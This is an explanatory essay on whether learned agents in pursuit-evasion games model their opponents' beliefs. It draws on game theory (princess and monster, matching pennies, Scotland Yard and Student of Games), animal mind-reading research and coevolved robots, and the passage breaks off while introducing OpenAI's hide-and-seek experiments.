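# Testing whether learned agents model other agents' beliefs in pursuit-evasion games

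## What it means for an evader to model a pursuer's belief

In pursuit-evasion problems, studied in mathematics and computer science, one agent (the pursuer) tries to find or catch another (the evader), which tries to avoid this. In hide-and-seek, these roles are called "seeker" and "hider". Rufus Isaacs, at the RAND Corporation, modeled the players as points moving through continuous space and applied this model to missile guidance. In 1976, Torrence Parsons put the problem on graphs, where players move from node to node and the usual question is how many pursuers are needed to guarantee a capture.

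What each player knows makes a difference only under partial observability, when an agent sees only part of the game's state because of, say, walls or a narrow camera angle. If both players can see the whole board, each knows everything. Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, describe a simple case with two drones, each of which sees the other only inside its own camera's field of view. The pursuer starts in one of two places, and the evader starts between them without knowing which one the pursuer is in. In the best plan, the evader turns briefly to check one place before committing to a direction. In *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), two pursuers chase an evader among buildings. One flies above the buildings with a downward camera,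 and the other flies at the evader's height with a forward camera. They share their sightings, but obstacles keep blocking their lines of view.

A good evader in a pursuit-evasion game might choose its moves based on where the pursuer believes it is. Or it might just react to what it sees, in ways that look cunning because of training. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart, even in a game with two hiding places.

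### How an artificial evader learns

Many artificial evaders learn from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup. An agent passes its internal state to a policy, the rule that picks an action. The environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the loop repeats. Training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, which might include a point for every step an evader stays free. The reward depends on outcomes, so training favours whatever internal process produces good ones.

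A reactive policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. Under partial observability this is often not enough, because a pursuer that has just stepped behind a wall is missing from the current observation but still in the game. The usual remedy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step the network computes h(t) = u(h(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) holds the newest observation and the agent's last action, and u is a learned update rule. The past can affect the next action only through h.

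The opponent usually learns too. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves. In a pursuit game, the two sides can take turns learning. In the routine that *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, one agent keeps its policy fixed while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. An agent can overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, so designers keep a pool of past opponents to train against, favoring the harder ones. Even so, an evader trained through self-play has adapted to particular pursuers, and some of its skill may be only a fit to their habits.

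### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about beliefs

"Belief" has a technical meaning here. It is a probability distribution, and it carries no suggestion of conscious thought. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the definitions in the course of presenting a neural method for learning such beliefs. Let S be the state of the game and H(i) the history of agent i, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Its zeroth-order belief is

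B0(i) = p(S | H(i)),

the probability of each possible state given that history. A pursuer that has lost sight of an evader and keeps a running estimate of where it could be has a belief of this order. *R2PS* (2025) builds such an estimate into its pursuit strategies.

The agent updates its belief using Bayes' rule: it pushes its old probabilities forward through the rules of movement, then reweights each possible state by how well it fits the new observation. A recurrent network's update has a similar form, combining an old summary with new evidence to produce a new summary. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether trained networks learn to do something like this belief update. They trained recurrent agents on single-agent navigation tasks, computed or approximated the correct belief separately,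 and estimated the mutual information between belief and hidden state, which measures how much one reveals about the other. During training, it rose for the variables that mattered to acting well and fell for those that did not. The networks were trained to estimate the value of actions, and they came to carry belief-like information because it helped with that.

So a learned evader may well hold a zeroth-order belief about where the pursuer is. Whether it holds anything about the pursuer's own belief is a separate matter. A first-order belief is agent i's estimate of another agent j's zeroth-order belief:

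B1(i) = p(B0(j) | H(i)).

An evader's model of a pursuer's belief is a distribution over distributions, because each belief the pursuer might hold is itself a distribution. Moreno and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which player 1 faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize, and may listen before opening one. Half the time the tiger growls, and player 1 learns which door it is behind. Player 2 is farther away and can hear whether there was a growl but not where it came from. After a growl, player 2 should conclude that player 1 is certain where the tiger is, even though player 2 doesn't know which door that is. After silence in the first round, player 1 still assigns each door a probability of 0.5. If player 2 tracks only the average of player 1's possible beliefs, it gets 0.5 for each door in both cases, so it can't tell whether player 1 is about to open a door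 or should listen again.

Beliefs can also be defined at higher orders, with second-order beliefs about first-order beliefs, and so on. Krusniak and colleagues note that the space of beliefs grows exponentially with the order. Instead of representing each order separately, their planner keeps one joint distribution over the state of the game and what every player may have observed, and uses it to compute how each player would act. It therefore accounts for the opponent's information without storing a separate representation of the opponent's belief. The same might be true of a trained agent, so researchers testing for belief modelling should not assume that they will find such a representation.

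Belief modelling means holding a first-order belief and using it to choose actions. The broader term "opponent model" covers any learned component that predicts an opponent's position, goal, action or belief, though most opponent models do not predict beliefs.

### Two shelters and a screen

Suppose an evader has two shelters, L on the left and R on the right. It enters R while the pursuer watches, and later crosses to L. The crossing can happen in two ways.

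In history A, the pursuer sees the evader cross and assigns a probability of 0.9 to L and 0.1 to R. In history B, a screen hides the path, so the pursuer misses the crossing and assigns 0.1 to L and 0.9 to R.

Then someone takes the screen away. The present scene is identical in histories A and B, with the evader in L and the pursuer in the same spot. Each agent also took the same path to its position in both histories.

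The pursuer will now search one shelter, choosing each with the probability it assigns to the evader being there. Before the search, the evader can stay in L or move back to R unseen. If the pursuer assigns probability b to L, the evader survives with probability 1 − b if it stays and b if it moves. In history A these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and in history B they are reversed. The evader should therefore move in A and stay in B, solely because the pursuer's belief differs.

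History B is a false-belief test, in which another agent's belief differs from the facts, so predicting its behavior from the facts gives the wrong answer. The evader is in L. If it expected the pursuer to search its actual location, it would move, usually into the place the pursuer was about to search. Psychologists have long given children tests of this form, and Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues gave one to a neural network that watched other agents (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). Unlike the children and the network, the evader has to act on its prediction, and it is never asked to make one.

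### Four kinds of evader

Now put four evaders into this game, each with a different way of choosing.

A reactive evader acts only on its present observation, which is the same in histories A and B, so it must move with the same probability q in both. It then survives with probability 0.1 + 0.8q in A and 0.9 − 0.8q in B. If the two histories are equally common, its average survival probability is 0.5 for any q. Training cannot improve on this, because the information that distinguishes A from B is no longer observable.

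Another evader uses memory to keep track of the pursuer's position, so it has a zeroth-order belief. In most pursuit games it would easily beat the reactive evader, because it remembers a pursuer that has gone round a corner. Here its average stays at 0.5, because the pursuer's path is identical in A and B, and so the evader's memory is identical too.

The evader with a line-of-sight rule remembers only whether the pursuer had a clear view of the crossing. It has learned to move if the view was clear and to stay if something blocked it. It picks the better option in both histories and survives with probability 0.9, even though it has no estimate of b.

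The evader that models beliefs reasons from what the pursuer saw. The pursuer saw the evader enter R. In A the pursuer also saw it leave, so b is about 0.9, while in B the pursuer did not see it leave, so b is about 0.1. The evader compares 1 − b with b and picks the larger, so it too survives with probability 0.9.

| Evader | What it carries from the past | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average survival, A and B equally common |
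|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Nothing | Same as in B | Same as in A | 0.5 |
| Remembers the pursuer's position | The pursuer's path | Same as in B | Same as in A | 0.5 |
| Line-of-sight rule | Whether the view of the crossing was clear | Move | Stay | 0.9 |
| Models beliefs | An estimate of the pursuer's probabilities | Move | Stay | 0.9 |

If an experiment ran both histories and the evader moved in A and stayed in B, the result could rule out the reactive evader and the one that tracks only position. But it could not distinguish the line-of-sight rule from belief modelling, because both produce the same actions and payoffs.

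There is some reason to expect training to settle on the rule. Lambrechts and colleagues found that networks keep information relevant to reward and discard the rest. For an evader trained only on two shelters and a screen, one stored bit earns exactly as much reward as a full estimate of the pursuer's probabilities. The full estimate might earn more in a more complex game.

### The logical problem

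Researchers who study animals met this difficulty decades ago and call it the logical problem. An evader cannot observe a pursuer's belief and can only infer it from cues such as the screen, the distance or the direction the pursuer was facing. But a rule that goes straight from cue to action could use the same cues without inferring the belief.

Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, reports the philosopher Robert Lurz's method for building the rival explanation. The method takes any hypothesis on which an animal predicts behaviour by attributing a mental state, and replaces the mental state with the observable facts on which the animal must base the attribution. This leaves the predictions unchanged. For the evader, "the pursuer believes I am in L, so it will search L" becomes "the pursuer had a clear view when I crossed to L, so it will search L".

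The first-order belief B1(i) is a probability given the history H(i), so it depends only on H(i). An action chosen from B1(i) is therefore also a function of H(i). This means that for every evader that models beliefs, some rule, possibly a complicated one, maps histories directly to the same actions.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that an animal that deceives another must at least know how its own behaviour changes the other's behaviour. This knowledge, which they call a behavioural abstraction, could be enough to explain deception by chimpanzees. They made the same argument about the competitive feeding experiments that were meant to settle whether chimpanzees know more than this. They wrote that "Control will chase control with no end in sight", and did not think better controls of the same type would help.

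An example is a version of the shelter game with a second pursuer, which hovers overhead and is in radio contact with the one on the ground. The screen hides the crossing from the ground pursuer but not from the one overhead. An evader whose rule concerns only the ground pursuer's view stays put and is probably caught, while one that models beliefs takes the radio message into account and moves. But moving doesn't prove that an evader models beliefs, because the rule "move if any pursuer in radio contact had a clear view" also fits both the old results and the new one.

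Povinelli and Vonk's own solution was to make the cue arbitrary. A chimpanzee would wear each of two buckets, one that it could see through and one that it could not, distinguishable only by colour. It would then see people wearing the buckets for the first time. If it begged from the person who could see, it could not have learned to do so from watching others. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) later tested chimpanzees with a related design. According to Buckner, Lurz argued that a cue-based explanation could also account for success on Povinelli and Vonk's proposed test.

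Halina (2015) argues in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* that the objection proves too much, because any theory that links observations through something unobserved can be rewritten as a direct link between the observations. The philosopher Carl Hempel had already described this as a general puzzle about theoretical terms. No single experiment can rule out such a rewriting, in animal psychology or anywhere else, but a collection of experiments can still count as evidence. Closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned head look very different, but each stops an agent from seeing. If an animal treats them all alike, the natural explanation is that it groups them by that shared consequence. Defenders of the cue rule can always extend it to cover the latest result, but Halina objects that they do so only afterwards and that the rule predicts nothing new.

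Buckner thinks the disagreement is about something more basic, namely what it takes to represent anything at all. People recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure, so a good enough disguise would fool anyone, but nobody concludes that people have no concept of a cow. Sceptics about animal minds need to explain why the same leniency does not apply to an animal's concept of seeing or believing, and their opponents need a criterion for when it does.

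Halina's reply seems more useful for trained agents, but success across varied cases counts as evidence only if those cases are new to the agent. A network that met screens, walls, darkness and distance in a hundred million training steps could have learned a separate response to each, so its success on all four would not show whether it groups them together. Unlike most animal researchers, people who train a network can record everything it has met, so they can hold back some ways of blocking a view and test the network on those.

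### Why a high escape rate settles nothing

Designers of pursuit games normally report how often the evader escapes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, a study of language models playing hide-and-seek, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) warn against treating such measures of success as evidence that a player infers its opponent's beliefs. A player can also earn a good payoff by exploiting regularities in the reward or how often its opponent takes each action.

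If nine in ten shelter games follow history A, a reactive evader that always moves survives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the time, even though it has no memory and does not represent the pursuer's beliefs. An evader that models those beliefs survives 0.9 of the time. With a hundred games for each evader, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. If every game follows history A, the two evaders survive equally often.

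An overall escape rate pools A and B, so it does not show that the evader that always moves survives only a tenth of the time in B. Separate rates for A and B would show this, but they would not detect an evader that follows the line-of-sight rule, which survives 90% of the time in both.

A low escape rate is no more informative. If the pursuer loses track of the evader altogether and assigns each shelter a probability of 0.5, the evader survives half the time whether it stays or moves. An evader with a perfect estimate of the pursuer's belief then does no better than one that chooses at random.

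## Solved games: the dark room and Scotland Yard

For a few pursuit games, researchers can compute how a good evader should play and use its moves to test whether good evasion requires a model of the pursuer's belief. Two of these are the princess and monster game, where the evader sees nothing of the pursuer before capture, and the board game Scotland Yard, where it sees every pursuer all the time.

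### The princess in the dark

Isaacs set out the princess and monster game in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. A monster hunts a princess in a dark room. Both know where the walls are, but neither learns anything about the other's movements until they come within a distance r, small compared with the room, at which point the monster catches her. The monster moves at a known speed and the princess moves however she likes. She tries to maximize the time until capture, and the monster tries to minimize it.

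Shmuel Gal solved the game in 1979 for convex rooms, where a straight line between any two points stays inside the room. He describes the solution in the opening chapter of *Search Theory*, edited by Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues (2013). The princess goes to a random place, stands still for a while, and then goes to another random place chosen independently of the last. This is a mixed strategy, which sets the probabilities of her choices and leaves each choice to chance.

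We can measure how much this gains her by comparing her with a princess who hides at random and never moves. A monster moving at speed 1 sweeps a strip of width 2r, so by time t it has covered an area of at most about 2rt. If the room has area μ, the princess is still free at time t with probability at least 1 − 2rt/μ. Integrating this over time gives an expected capture time of at least about μ/(4r). The monster can achieve roughly this time by planning an efficient route through the whole room and tossing a coin to decide which direction to follow it in.

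If she moves as Gal recommends, the expected time doubles to about μ/2r. Hohzaki (2016), in the survey *Search Games*, gives the same limit and credits it to Fitzgerald as well as Gal. The time doubles roughly because her moves make the monster's memory useless. A princess who never moves cannot be in the part of the room that the monster has already searched, so the area where she could be keeps shrinking. Once she has moved to a new random place, she is as likely to be in the searched part as anywhere else. The monster's chance of finding her therefore stays at about 2r/μ per unit of time, so the average wait is about μ/2r. In a room of 400 square metres, with r at half a metre and a monster walking at one metre per second, a motionless princess lasts about 200 seconds and a moving one about 400.

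If she waits too long between moves, the monster can search much of the room in that time, and she is not much better off than if she never moved. If her waits are too short, she spends much of her time walking and may run into the monster.

The monster has a zeroth-order belief about where the princess is, and her strategy works by keeping that belief spread across the room. She needs only a timer and a source of random numbers to follow it, and never has to estimate the monster's belief. The strategy protects her equally well against a monster with very strange beliefs. Gal had to consider what a monster could infer when he proved the theorem, but the princess can follow his instructions without doing so.

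If the princess sometimes glimpses the monster, she has a use for memory, but only to remember the monster's position. In Gal's strategy, the monster divides the room into narrow rectangles, picks one at random, searches it for some time and then goes to another. Gal notes that this would work badly against a princess who gets occasional glimpses, presumably because she could keep away from the rectangle being searched. Lalley and Robbins designed a more robust search in 1988, in which the monster walks straight until it reaches a wall, then sets off in a new random direction.

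Even on a line, a searcher can lose time by being predictable. If both players move at speed 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, the searcher's obvious plan is to start at a random end and sweep to the other. The hider's best reply is to start close to a random end and run towards the opposite one, which gives an average capture time of 3/2. Researchers had assumed this was the solution until *The "Princess and Monster" game on an interval* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2008) showed that a searcher can lower the average with a more complicated mixture of strategies. Hohzaki gives bounds of 15/11 and 13/9, or about 1.36 and 1.44, on the average capture time when both sides play optimally.

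### Two shelters and a strategic pursuer

In the shelter game of histories A and B, the pursuer was easy to beat because its search followed its beliefs. A strategic pursuer knows that the evader can change shelters unseen just before the search, so it has to consider where the evader will be by then.

Let p be the probability that the evader ends up in L, and s the probability that the pursuer searches L. The evader survives if the two choose different shelters, which happens with probability

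p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)(s − 1/2).

If p is 1/2, the last term disappears and the evader survives half the time, whatever the pursuer does. With any other p, the pursuer can do better. If p is 0.7, for example, the pursuer can search L every time, and the evader survives only 30% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the pursuer, so both should toss a fair coin. Neither can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this game matching pennies.

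The evader now stays or moves with probability 1/2 each in both histories A and B. It may know that the pursuer missed the crossing in B, but this knowledge does not help it, and a reactive evader that tosses a coin plays just as well.

The coin toss is safe, but against the original pursuer it gives up the 90% survival rate that an evader can reach by using the pursuer's beliefs. So belief modelling is visible in an evader's behaviour only if the evader can exploit the pursuer's beliefs. An experimenter looking for belief modelling should choose a pursuer with exploitable beliefs over a stronger opponent.

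This result also depends on moving carrying no penalty. Suppose that moving itself lowers the evader's survival probability by c, and that the pursuer's 0.9 and 0.1 are accurate probabilities given what it saw. Evaders then have a reason to stay, so a strategic pursuer will favour the shelter where it thinks the evader started, searching it with probability (1 + c)/2.

In history A the evader really is in that shelter. Staying and moving each give it an expected payoff of (1 − c)/2, and in equilibrium it moves with probability 4/9, which leaves the pursuer facing even odds. In history B the evader is in the other shelter, so it should always stay, and it survives with probability (1 + c)/2. The pursuer's mistake therefore raises the evader's expected payoff by c, from 0.45 in A to 0.55 in B if c is 0.1. Penalizing the move would let an experimenter see a difference between A and B even against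 a strategic pursuer, though a line-of-sight rule could produce the same difference.

Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route*, analyse a larger game. A hider puts a treasure in one of several places, and a seeker visits them in some order. Partway through, the hider sees the route so far and may move the treasure once, to a place the seeker has not visited. The hider's payoff is the distance the seeker travels before finding the treasure, minus any penalty for moving it.

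The hider does better against a seeker that is unaware of this option than against one that anticipates it. It gains less from seeing the route when the cost is higher or the information comes later. The hider benefits from the unaware seeker's false belief that the treasure will stay put, but the hider's calculation uses only the places already visited and the routes the seeker might still be following. The hider can therefore exploit the false belief without representing it.

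### Chimpanzees at equilibrium

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), mother-and-child pairs of chimpanzees played versions of matching pennies on touch screens. Each animal pressed a left or right button. The Matcher won food if both pressed the same side, and the Mismatcher won food if they pressed different sides. Each then saw the other's choice.

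The three versions differed only in the Matcher's rewards. Equilibrium theory predicts that the Matcher will press each button half the time in every version, while the Mismatcher will change its behaviour even though its own rewards stay the same. Each player has to choose its probabilities so that the other cannot gain by favouring one side. If a match on the left earns the Matcher three times as much as a match on the right, the Mismatcher has to press right three times as often as left, or 75% of the time.

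The predicted rates of pressing right for the Mismatchers were 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80, and the chimpanzees' actual rates were 0.50, 0.73 and 0.79. Two groups of people played one of the three versions, also without being told their opponents' payoffs. They missed the predictions by 0.135 on average, compared with 0.02 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees played many more trials, but they were still closer to the predictions when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400 trials.

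The chimpanzees' average rates could come from something simpler than reasoning about their opponents' minds, even though textbook accounts of equilibrium assume that each player correctly anticipates the other. Martin and colleagues fitted a learning model in which a player keeps a running estimate of how often its opponent has recently chosen each side, then favours the button with the best expected reward given that estimate. The chimpanzees responded more strongly to recent choices than the people did. This comparison left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which play was extremely biased towards one side of the screen, and Martin and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

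A running estimate of an opponent's choices is an opponent model, but it does not represent the opponent's beliefs. Such an estimate influenced the chimpanzees' play, which suggests that they did not simply choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, since a player doing so would ignore the opponent's past choices. They seem to have reached the equilibrium frequencies on average by reacting to each other. They had no chance to show belief modelling in this game, because neither animal ever saw something relevant that the other had missed.

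### What Mr X knows

In Scotland Yard, the evader, Mr X, moves secretly around a map of London with 199 stations. The pursuers are detectives, whose positions are visible. After each of Mr X's moves, the detectives learn what kind of transport he used, such as a taxi or a bus, and on certain rounds he must reveal his location. They win if they catch him within 24 rounds.

Scotland Yard separates zeroth-order and first-order beliefs very cleanly. Mr X knows where everyone is, so his zeroth-order belief contains no uncertainty. The detectives are uncertain where he is, but he knows every clue they have received. If he also knows what strategy they expect from him, he can work out the exact probability they should assign to each station. In the notation of the previous section, his first-order belief B1 then puts all its weight on a single B0.

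Schmid's thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), describes a miniature version of Scotland Yard called Glasses, after the shape of its map. It has 11 stations, an invisible evader in the middle and two visible chasers at the edges, and the evader wins by surviving three turns. Schmid points out that the evader's moves are hidden, unlike actions in poker, so the number of places the evader could be changes as the game goes on.

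*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021), first circulated as Player of Games, presents a program that plays the full game of Scotland Yard, as well as chess, Go and poker. The program treats the detectives as a single player.

### How Student of Games hides

The program starts from the public state, which is everything both sides have observed: the detectives' positions, the transport Mr X has used and the places where he has shown himself. It then adds a probability for each private situation a player could be in. The detectives have no private information, so they need only one entry, while Mr X needs 199, one for each station where he might be. Schmid and colleagues call this combination a public belief state.

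The probabilities depend on Mr X's strategy, as a small invented example shows. Suppose he has just shown himself and then taken a taxi to one of two stations, Near or Far. The detectives can check only one station, and they catch him if he is there. Otherwise, he always escapes from Far but only half the time from Near, because the detectives are close to it.

If Mr X goes to Far with probability x, the detectives should assign x to Far and 1 − x to Near. He survives with probability (1 − x)/2 if they check Far and x if they check Near. His best plan makes these equal, which gives x = 1/3 and a survival probability of 1/3. He should therefore go to Near, the worse station, two times out of three, because going to Far more often would make the detectives expect him there. The detectives should check Far with probability 2/3.

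Student of Games finds such mixtures using counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays both sides and repeatedly adjusts their strategies. Each round, it calculates every action's regret, which is how much more that action would have scored than the current strategy did. It adds this to the action's running total, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

Suppose both sides in the example start at fifty-fifty. Far is then worth 0.5 to Mr X, Near is worth 0.25 and his strategy earns 0.375, so the regrets are +0.125 for Far and −0.125 for Near. In the next round he always goes to Far. But the detectives made the same kind of correction and now always check Far, so Far is worth 0 and Near is worth 0.5. His total regrets become 0.125 for Far and 0.375 for Near, and he goes to Far a quarter of the time. The strategies keep swinging, but their average approaches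 the equilibrium. Student of Games uses a refinement that resets negative totals to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average.

The full game is far too big to treat this way from start to finish, so the program looks ahead from the current position using a search tree that it extends as it goes:

1. It updates the regrets throughout the current tree. On the way down, it recalculates the probability of each of Mr X's possible stations from the strategy it is considering.
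2. Where the tree ends, a neural network estimates how the game will turn out. Its input includes the 199 probabilities, the detectives' positions, everyone's remaining tickets and the round number. It returns a value for every station where Mr X might be.
3. The program simulates a line of play, adds the new public state that it reaches to the tree, and returns to the first step.

At the end it has a strategy for every station where Mr X could be, and he follows the one for his actual station. The other strategies matter because the detectives don't know where he is. What they infer from a bus ride depends on what he would have done from each possible station, and their inference affects how safe the ride is.

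The network learns through self-play, and further searches supply the values it trains on. With a perfectly accurate network, the search would converge to an equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues prove that the remaining weakness in the search's strategy has two parts: one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds of correction, and the other depends on the network's errors.

Student of Games fits the definition of belief modelling. When it plays Mr X, it holds a probability distribution over his location and uses it to choose his moves. Mr X already knows where he is, so the uncertainty in that distribution can only be the detectives'. But the designers wrote the calculation that produces these distributions, and training taught the network to estimate their value.

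They also describe what well-informed detectives should believe, given the strategy the program has computed. Real detectives might be convinced that Mr X always runs for the farthest station, but the program has no component that estimates such mistakes, because it aims for a strategy that holds up against any opponent. In the shelter game with free moves, tossing a coin in both A and B would be an optimal strategy for its search to find. An experimenter who watched only its choices could not tell it from a reactive evader, even though its code contains a belief model.

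### Results on the full board

The strongest earlier program, PimBot, samples places where Mr X might be and searches from each as if his position were known, with help from game-specific rules of thumb. A known weakness of searching this way is that moves earn no credit for keeping his position hidden, so only the rules of thumb can reward concealment.

Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot while using 400 simulations per move to PimBot's 10 million. Each comparison covered 2,000 games, so the margin of error is about two percentage points. Increasing PimBot's search from 1 million simulations to 10 million did not improve its results. On the Glasses map, where researchers can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could gain, more training and more search both made Student of Games harder to exploit.

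The 55% combines games as Mr X with games as the detectives, so it doesn't measure evasion alone. It also doesn't show how much the belief distribution contributes, because the two programs differ in their search methods and in whether they use a trained network. A more direct test would replace the 199 probabilities with a flat distribution and measure how much sooner the detectives catch Mr X. Schmid and colleagues did not run this test. Their method also has to list every private situation a player could be in, which is easy with 199 stations but takes too much computation in some larger games.

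Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning have no such guarantee of approaching equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues trained agents with three standard methods on Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards, and calculated how much each would lose to the best possible opponent. The best policy-gradient agent would lose about 0.08 chips a hand, a deep Q-network about 0.9 and a simple table-based learner about 1.3. If pursuers trained in these ways are similarly exploitable, an evader that learns against them may benefit from modelling their beliefs, or from learning their habits without modelling beliefs.

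## Evolved chasers, robot prey and self-trained hide-and-seek players

Schmid and colleagues built a belief calculation into Student of Games. Most evaders that learn a pursuit game have no such calculation built in. They start out playing badly and improve against pursuers that are also improving. Such an evader can learn to model its pursuer's belief only if it can sense something about what the pursuer has seen, and usually it must also remember this. In some of the best-known experiments, the evader could not meet these conditions.

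### Prediction for the pursuer, surprise for the evader

Competition alone can produce competent chasers. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved control programs for simulated vehicles and scored each program on games of tag against opponents picked at random from the same population. The early programs played very badly, but slightly better ones exploited their weaknesses, and play improved.

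Miller and Cliff (1994) suggested in *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I* that, in such an arms race, good pursuit may often require prediction and "mind-reading", while good evasion may require unpredictable or deceptive tactics. Animals that chase other animals evolve ways to track and predict movement. A fox could easily intercept a rabbit that always took the shortest escape route, so a rabbit benefits from being hard to predict. Biologists call this adaptive unpredictability protean behaviour.

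That makes the pursuer the mind-reader, and the examples mostly concern predicting where a body will move next. Like the princess in the dark room, an evader needs only a source of randomness to be unpredictable. Deception comes closer to belief modelling, because a deceiver benefits from its victim's false belief, but Surve and colleagues' treasure-hider could benefit from that belief without representing it.

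The animal evidence also fits simple rules. A moth that hears loud bat ultrasound may dive, loop or tumble erratically. Roeder and Treat found in 1961 that moths able to tumble had a 40% higher escape rate, on average, than moths that could not. The moth responds to how loud the bat is now, so a reactive policy with a random element would behave the same way. More generally, prey animals flee in a straight line from a distant predator, zigzag when it starts to catch up and convulse if it catches them. Distance alone could determine which of these they do. Tumbling evolved because bats are good at predicting smooth flight, but a moth can tumble without representing anything about the bat.

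In simulations published in a companion paper in 1996, Cliff and Miller evolved robots' eyes together with the recurrent neural networks that controlled them. The recurrence gave the agents some memory. Pursuers usually evolved forward-facing eyes, as cheetahs have, and evaders evolved eyes that faced sideways or even backwards. Both sides became good at the game, but each was specially adapted to its current opponents' behaviour. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada add in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots* that some of these agents could beat opponents from about a hundred generations earlier, though not every run produced successful pursuers and evaders.

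An evader with backward-facing eyes can watch its pursuer while running away. It needs to do this to avoid the pursuer, and would also need to do it to work out what the pursuer had seen, so the position of its eyes is not evidence for or against belief modelling. Cliff and Miller measured how well their agents chased and escaped, but did not test whether they modelled beliefs.

### Robot predators and short-sighted prey

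In *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, Floreano and Nolfi evolved controllers for a simulated predator and prey, both modeled on the Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot. Floreano and colleagues also ran the contest on real robots, with power cables hung from a rotating bar to prevent tangling.

The arena was a square 47 cm across with high white walls. The predator had a strip of light sensors covering 36 degrees, and the prey carried a black knob, which the predator could see from anywhere in the arena if it was facing the prey. The prey had no vision, but its top speed was twice the predator's. Both robots had eight infrared sensors, which detected a wall from about 3 cm and another robot from about 1 cm.

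The game hid information, nearly all of it from the prey. The robots started each contest half the arena's width apart, well beyond the prey's sensor range. The prey could not sense where the predator was for most of the chase, or which way it was facing, so it could not tell whether the predator had seen it. Even a much better controller could not have usefully estimated this predator's belief from those sensors.

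Each controller was a tiny network with two output units, one for each wheel. These units received the sensor readings and their own previous outputs, so the network carried only the latest command to each wheel from one step to the next. The prey's network had 20 connections and 2 thresholds, each encoded in five bits, which made its genome 110 bits long, while the predator's genome was 160 bits long.

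Floreano and Nolfi evolved 100 predators and 100 prey for 100 generations. Each individual competed against the best opponents from the previous ten generations. The prey's score was the fraction of 500 steps it survived, and the predator's score was one minus that fraction. The best 20 on each side reproduced, with random mutation.

By generation 20 the predators tracked the prey visually, while the prey followed walls and avoided obstacles. By generation 70 the prey turned on the spot and backed away quickly whenever the predator attacked. By generation 90 the predators used a "spider strategy" in which they slowly backed up to a wall and waited there for the prey.

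The spider strategy does not require the predator to work out where its prey will go, although it looks like an ambush. A fast prey that can detect another robot from only a centimetre away has almost no time to turn, so a predator that stays near a wall will often catch prey that run along walls. A few connections that turn the wheels backwards and stop them at the wall would be enough to produce this behaviour. The scoring allowed it by rewarding quick capture but not getting closer to the prey. Cliff and Miller had included distance in their scores, and Floreano and colleagues argue that this difference significantly affected the behaviours that evolved.

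Floreano and Nolfi tested whether the late predators had learned to predict prey in general, in which case they should also have coped with older kinds. They used Cliff and Miller's method of replaying the best individuals of each generation against the best opponents of every earlier one. Predators from around generation 90 could hardly catch the best prey from generations 0 to 10, 35 to 50 or 70 to 80. They had adapted to the prey of the last few generations and lost the ability to deal with others.

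This also helps explain why, as Floreano and colleagues describe, predators and prey kept rediscovering the same class of strategies. Once predators can no longer catch an old kind of prey, mutations that bring it back do well, and then predators that can catch it do well again. Average scores rose and fell in turn, and the pattern continued when Floreano and Nolfi extended a run to 500 generations.

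In such a cycle, selection between generations shapes how prey respond to the predator, because prey that responded differently were caught sooner and left fewer descendants. Prey may therefore seem able to counter whatever the predator tries without having to work anything out during the chase.

Floreano and Nolfi also tested the idea of protean behaviour directly, by comparing three types of controller. In the original type, a robot's connection strengths stayed fixed for life. In the second, evolution could add random noise to each connection, up to a level as large as the strongest possible connection. In the third, connections started at random strengths and changed during the chase according to how active the units they joined were. The prey used noise to produce random paths, while the predators benefited from connections that changed with experience. Miller and Cliff had proposed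 roughly this division, in which the prey needed no information about the predator to move randomly.

In 2009, Kyung-Joong Kim and Hod Lipson had one robot model another more directly, though not in a pursuit game. It watched the other robot move towards a light source and inferred a neural controller that could have produced those movements. A pursuer or evader could use such a controller to predict its opponent. To predict a robot with a false belief, the observer would also have to feed the controller only what that robot had sensed, even if the observer knew more. Reproducing the other robot's path in full view does not show that the observer can do this.

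### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

The best-known learned evaders come from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a physically realistic simulation with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

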